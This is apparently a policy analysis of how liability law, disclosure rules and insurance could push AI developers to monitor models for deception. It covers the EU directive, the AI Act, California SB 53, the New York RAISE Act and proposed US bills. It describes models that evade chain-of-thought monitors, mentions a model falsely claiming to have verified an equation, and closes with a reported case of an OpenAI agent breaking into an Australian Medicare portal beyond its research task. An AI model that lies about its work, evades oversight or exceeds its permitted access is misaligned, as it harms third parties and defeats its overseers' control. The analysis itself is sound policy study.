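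In "Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence" (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes punitive damages for smaller accidents that reveal a risk of a disaster too large for any firm or insurer to cover. Suppose one in every 1,000 such accidents would instead have caused a $1 trillion disaster. Adding $1 billion to the damages for each accident would make developers take that risk into account. But if the accident caused $10 million of harm, the punitive award would be 100 times the compensation. The jury would also have to estimate the probability of a disaster that has never happened.

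### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU is extending a form of strict liability to software. Member states must apply *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) to products placed on the market from December 9, 2026. A claimant must prove that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused the damage, but does not have to prove that the developer was careless.

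The directive covers few of the losses that a model's lies typically cause. Only individuals can claim compensation, and only for the following kinds of damage:

- death or injury, including medically recognised harm to mental health;
- damage to property, unless they use it only for work;
- destruction or corruption of data that they do not use for work.

If an agent falsely reports that it has backed up someone's family photos and then deletes the originals, the owner might have a claim. If it falsely reports that it has paid a bill, the directive doesn't cover the late fee, because that is a purely financial loss. A company that ships broken software because of a false test report has no claim either.

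Where the directive applies, the injured person can often choose whom to sue. A deployer that sells a product under its own name counts as the manufacturer. The developer of the model inside that product can also be liable, as the maker of a defective component, and either may have to pay the full compensation. A deployer that substantially modifies a model outside the developer's control, then sells it or puts it to commercial use, takes on a manufacturer's liability.

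No contract can limit what the injured person recovers, but the directive does not generally override liability caps between firms. A deployer that compensates a customer might therefore recover only a year's fees from the developer, if their contract sets that cap. Firms can also agree in advance that a small software maker will not have to reimburse the company that builds its software into a product.

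A developer has a defence if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time would not have allowed anyone to discover the defect. This might protect a developer whose system deceives in a new way that no known test could find. The defence becomes harder to use as researchers publish better probes.

For purely financial losses, other law may still make a deployer pay. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$812 after its chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The passenger only had to show that the airline had been careless about the chatbot's accuracy, not that the chatbot had lied. This standard makes claims easier to win, but it gives deployers no more reason to prevent lies than to prevent other errors.

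The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people who sue for negligence under national law. In some cases, courts would have presumed that a defendant's failure to take care had caused the AI system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. A European company that loses money because of a model's deceptive output therefore has to rely on its contract and on national law.

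### Monitoring records as evidence

Under the new product liability rules, a claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It can also presume a defect when technical complexity makes the case excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. The defendant can try to rebut either presumption.

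Monitoring logs could be valuable evidence for a claimant. Anthropic's staff review only about one in 2,000 of the transcripts that its monitors flag, so if nobody read a customer's flagged session, the customer could argue that the company ignored a warning.

This risk can make monitoring a worse investment. In the earlier example of a developer facing a possible $20 billion loss under strict liability, suppose victims win 30% of the time without monitoring records and 60% of the time with them. Without monitoring, the developer expects to pay 30% of $400 million, or $120 million. With monitoring, it expects to pay 60% of $160 million, or $96 million. Monitoring costs $200 million but cuts the developer's expected liability by only $24 million.

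If courts presumed a defect whenever a developer had kept no records, and the developer could not rebut that presumption, going without monitoring would cost it $400 million. With monitoring, its total cost would be $296 million, including the remaining liability, so it would buy the monitoring. The directive does not create this presumption. A court can order a defendant to disclose only the evidence it has, and a developer that never ran a monitor has no logs to withhold.

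Legislators could stop claimants from using a developer's own monitoring records against it, as some US states do for voluntary environmental audits. Developers would then have less to fear from monitoring, but victims would lose some of their best evidence.

### What developers must disclose

Unlike liability, disclosure duties apply before anyone is harmed. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and attack, and report serious incidents.

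Developers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet the code and California's law, lists model deception as a possible cause of loss of control. It places models in three tiers. A model reaches the second tier if it can reliably evade detection, including monitoring of its chain of thought, and the third if monitors can no longer rule out that it is evading human control. OpenAI calls most of this scheme exploratory. The tiers depend on a model's capabilities, so a model that lied to users often but clumsily could stay in the lowest tier.

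The Act separately bans AI systems that use purposefully deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. It is unclear whether the ban covers a model that learned to lie in training without anyone intending it to.

California's SB 53 refers to deception more directly. The text archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires developers to report a model that deceives them to defeat their controls or monitoring. The duty applies only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. Ordinary lies to users are therefore not reportable, and Sol's false claim to have verified an equation would almost certainly not have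 qualified.

New York's amended RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, contains the same deception clause. The New York State Senate's text gives developers less time to report than California does.

| Law | Models covered | Deadline for reporting incidents | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Presumed above 10^25 operations | Without undue delay | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
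| California SB 53 | Above 10^26 operations | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Above 10^26 operations | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million for a first violation, then $3 million |

Both state laws define a frontier model by its training compute, so an efficiently trained model can fall outside them however capable it is. The penalties in both states apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A smaller developer of a frontier model must still report incidents, but it faces no fine under these provisions if it doesn't.

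Neither state sets a minimum level of monitoring. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains, among other things, how they manage catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. A developer that promised to monitor all internal use and secretly stopped could be fined for breaking its framework or for misleading the public about it. The risk of a fine gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep the promises vague.

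The state fines are far smaller than the cost of monitoring. A developer would have to commit 200 violations at California's maximum fine to owe the $200 million that monitoring costs in the example. The EU's maximum could deter developers. Three percent of OpenAI's 2025 revenue is about $390 million, so skipping $200 million of monitoring would lose money on average if the chance of a maximum fine were above about 51%.

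Legislators in both states weakened their bills before finalizing them. California cut SB 53's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a State Assembly committee analysis. New York originally set its maximum penalties at $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that New York also dropped a requirement for outside audits. An audit would have been more likely than a published framework to reveal that a developer had cut its monitoring.

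New York may still add requirements. Its Department of Financial Services has broad power to write further rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

Customers will learn little from the incident reports. California and New York exempt them from public records laws and will publish only anonymised summaries, from 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. More may emerge through California's whistleblower protections. Staff who handle critical safety incidents can tell the authorities if they reasonably believe that their employer has broken the law, and the employer can't retaliate.

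There are few official estimates of what these laws cost. The California Legislature's analysis of an earlier version of SB 53 put the cost to taxpayers, through the state justice department, in the low millions of dollars a year. New York will recover its administrative costs from large developers. If its office spent $10 million a year and five developers split the bill equally, each would pay $2 million, or 1% of the monitoring cost in the example.

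The European Commission estimated in 2021 that a company using a high-risk AI system would spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight. The estimate predates the rules for general-purpose models. That cost comes to 5 to 8 cents a session for a firm with 100,000 sessions a year, but €5 to €8 a session for a firm with 1,000, which is why small deployers object to fixed duties.

### Bills in the US Congress

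Federal law could replace some of these state duties. In October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) explains that the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls, so deception would matter only as a means to one of these.

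Under the draft, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess developers and their models. Evaluators who found an imminent risk of this kind would have 72 hours to report it. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results, though the evaluators would still rely on developers for repeat business.

The draft would also override some state laws and, depending on the final wording, could remove the California and New York duties to report a model that deceives its developer. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic promised to revise the draft after safety advocates objected. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill from Representatives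 Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, and argues that the draft could make a dangerous model legally harder to block than it is today.

Two Senate bills from 2025 would divide liability in opposite ways. The AI LEAD Act would let people harmed by an AI system sue its developer under federal product liability rules. The RISE Act would shield developers from some lawsuits when a professional such as a doctor or lawyer uses their model, provided the developers publish certain information about it. The professional would remain responsible for checking the model's work. This is sensible if the professional can recognise a false answer, but the developer may be the only one able to check the model's activations for signs of deception.

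### Insurance

Compulsory insurance could solve the problem of firms that can't pay. If a developer had to insure the full $20 billion and the insurer charged exactly the expected loss, the premium would be $400 million without monitoring and $160 million with it. The $240 million reduction would pay for the monitoring, even at a developer with only $5 billion.

Few such developers would buy that cover voluntarily. Without insurance, the developer with $5 billion and no monitor expects to pay only $100 million a year, so a $400 million premium would mostly buy protection for other people. A low compulsory minimum would also give developers little reason to monitor. If the law required $1 billion of cover, monitoring would lower the premium by $12 million. The requirement would have to reach about $16.7 billion before the saving covered the cost of monitoring.

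Insurers have offered only limited cover for AI risks. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks. The following month, it reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI from some policies. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for US insurers, has offered optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability insurance. Insurers particularly worry that one fault in a popular model could produce thousands of claims at once.

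Some specialists sell insurance for AI. In 2025, Armilla launched policies through the Lloyd's market that cover legal claims when an AI tool performs worse than expected. A policy that compares a tool with its initial performance might pay nothing for a model that has lied at the same rate from the start.

The US nuclear industry shows how a larger scheme might work. Operators must carry $500 million of insurance per site and contribute to a shared fund if an accident costs more, which brings the total coverage to about $16 billion. A similar fund for AI would give each developer a financial reason to care about its rivals' monitors. But the nuclear risk is spread over dozens of reactors, while five AI developers splitting a $16 billion loss equally would each owe $3.2 billion.

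If insurers could not tell good monitoring from bad and charged every developer the same premium, monitoring more would not save developers money, and compulsory insurance might make them less careful. Small deployers could also struggle to pay. A minimum annual premium of $5,000 would add $5 to the cost of each session for a firm that runs 1,000 sessions a year.

### Who would pay for the Medicare breach

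In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents released in parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another agency, the agent ran its own instructions on the portal's server. It read parts of internal program files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

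The agent broke in on June 19. OpenAI's security team reviewed billions of training and evaluation runs and had documented the breach by August 12, but waited another 29 days to notify Services Australia, which runs the portal. The team emailed an address for tips from the public, where staff noticed the message about a day and a half later.

Services Australia then had to confirm the flaw and secure the portal. If 20 people each spent two weeks on this at $50 an hour, their time would cost $80,000. The agency could sue OpenAI for negligence, but the legal fees might exceed the award, and courts often limit claims for purely financial loss. The EU's new directive wouldn't cover these costs even if the breach had happened in Europe, because it doesn't compensate public agencies.

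Under the Hand rule, OpenAI's liability would depend partly on how much it would have cost to prevent the breach. In Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales argues that a developer can simply disconnect the computer from the internet. Complete disconnection might have prevented the agent from researching medical spending. A stored copy of the web, or a monitor that stopped the agent when it began to probe the server, would have allowed the research but cost OpenAI more.

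Walsh also wants Australia to prosecute the company. The lawyer Blaine Hattie told Information Age that this would be very difficult, because an AI agent can't legally have intent or knowledge. Prosecutors would have to prove that the people or company behind it had the intent or knowledge the offence requires. Even a successful prosecution might lead only to a fine paid to the state, with nothing for the agency that did the repairs.

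OpenAI's insurers would normally pay only if the company were legally liable and its policy covered the incident. On the known facts, Services Australia seems likely to bear most of its own costs.

OpenAI probably would not have had to report the breach under the California or New York law either, because the breach injured nobody and OpenAI has not described the agent as deceiving the company. Australia expects to introduce national AI standards in 2027, which may require developers to report such break-ins. A 72-hour deadline starting on August 12 would have brought the warning almost four weeks earlier, but it would not have shortened the 54 days OpenAI took to document the breach.
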